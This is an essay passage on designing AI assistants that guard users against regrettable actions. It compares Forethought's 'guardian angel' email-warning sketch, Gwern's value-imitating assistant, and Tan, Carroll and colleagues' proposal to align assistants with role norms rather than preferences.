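Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on possible AI tools, proposes a "guardian angel" that works across a person's email, chat and phone. It would aim to serve what the person will endorse later by looking for risky actions and signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry. Depending on the severity, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. Users could also let it alert someone they trust.

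One suggested starting point is a tool that guards against heated emails. It would flag an email's tone and offer a calmer version, a second opinion, or a review after a cooling-off period. This covers most of the responses between informing and delaying, and the user can still send the original.

Forethought expects users to find such a tool annoying unless it is very reliable. Suppose, for example, that someone sends 1,000 messages and would regret 5 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the regrettable messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would give 4 or 5 useful warnings and about 50 false ones. Only about one warning in twelve would be right, and many users would stop reading the warnings. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the others, nearly half the warnings would be right.

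To learn what people endorse, the developer has to ask them later. In a related sketch of a recommender system, Forethought suggests collecting ratings a few days after people see something, along with occasional longer interviews. But if the guard stops a message, nobody learns how the colleague would have reacted, so the user may credit the guard with preventing a disaster when the colleague would have apologized. A developer could instead withhold some warnings at random and compare the results, at least for messages where little is at stake.

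Forethought acknowledges that people may find the tool paternalistic and suggests presenting it as a way to catch silly mistakes. That might reassure them, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake. Another suggested project would flag actions an employee might regret at work, using the organization's handbook and policies as background. Such a tool could protect the employer from regret rather than the employee, for example by warning against a complaint about unpaid overtime that the employee would be proud of in a year.

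*Guardian Angels* proposes a different assistant under a similar name. It is a language model that keeps training on one person's writing, choices and corrections until it can imitate that person's values, and it asks the person when it is unsure. It doesn't watch for regret in particular. The person decides what is worth doing, and copies of the model do the work. Gwern, who has founded a startup to build this assistant, thinks it would serve people better than current chatbots, whose developers have reasons to sell advertising and subscriptions.

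Training a model on the user's own data would help with the would-be baker, whose two years of notes a general-purpose assistant might never see. But imitating someone doesn't determine which of their conflicting wishes the model should imitate. A model trained on all of someone's emails also learns from the angry ones, and might write a better angry email. Asking the user to confirm before sending doesn't help much, because the furious user will say yes. The training would need to give some corrections more weight, such as those the user made the next morning, and that requires choosing which kind of preference to serve.

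### Norms for the role of assistant

One response to these difficulties is to stop looking for the right preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should instead align an assistant with norms suited to its role. They think people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that these preferences change with time and context. When a person's preferences conflict, the assistant can't determine which to serve from the preferences alone.

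People already judge human roles in this way. If an elderly customer asks to withdraw all their savings in cash, a good bank clerk asks whether someone has phoned them about the money. The clerk asks because this is part of doing the job well, without first working out whether the customer's present wish outranks the one they will have tomorrow.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would admit when it is uncertain what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, as with the bakery and the old job, it would help the user make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It would respect the user's underlying values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, so it might dissuade an angry user from harming someone and refuse a request to harm that person directly.

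Tan and colleagues argue that developers already train assistants on something like a standard of good assistance. In RLHF, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it. These judgements are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences. A developer could therefore train an assistant on judgements of what good assistance looks like, and separately have it learn what each user wants. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, Tan and colleagues accept that satisfying preferences may be good enough.

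The most serious objection is that these norms reproduce the original conflict. The first is to respect the user's autonomy, and the second is to put the user's values ahead of an immediate request. At 23:40 the first seems to favour playing the episode and the second may favour refusing. To decide whether the request goes against the user's values, the assistant has to judge whether the request is a lapse or a change of mind, so it still needs an account of which wishes count. A norm of always following the latest instruction would avoid that judgement, but it would amount to serving momentary preferences.

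A defender can answer that norms can settle who decides without identifying what the user really wants. An assistant could follow the rule "Keep a limit the user has set until the agreed conditions for lifting it are met" without ranking the user's wishes. Doctors similarly follow rules about consent without a theory of each patient's true self. Such rules work well for the limit and for an angry message the user has asked the assistant to hold overnight. They give less guidance about the bicycle or the resignation, where the user has agreed to nothing in advance.

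Tan and colleagues say that everyone affected should negotiate the rules, but at present companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write most of them, with some public consultation. Whoever writes them will need reasons for choosing a ten-minute delay over an hour, or for letting users cancel a limit at once. Those reasons will include what people say they want when calm and what they later regret. Tan and colleagues can accept this, since they treat expressed preferences as information about what matters and object only to making those preferences the goal.
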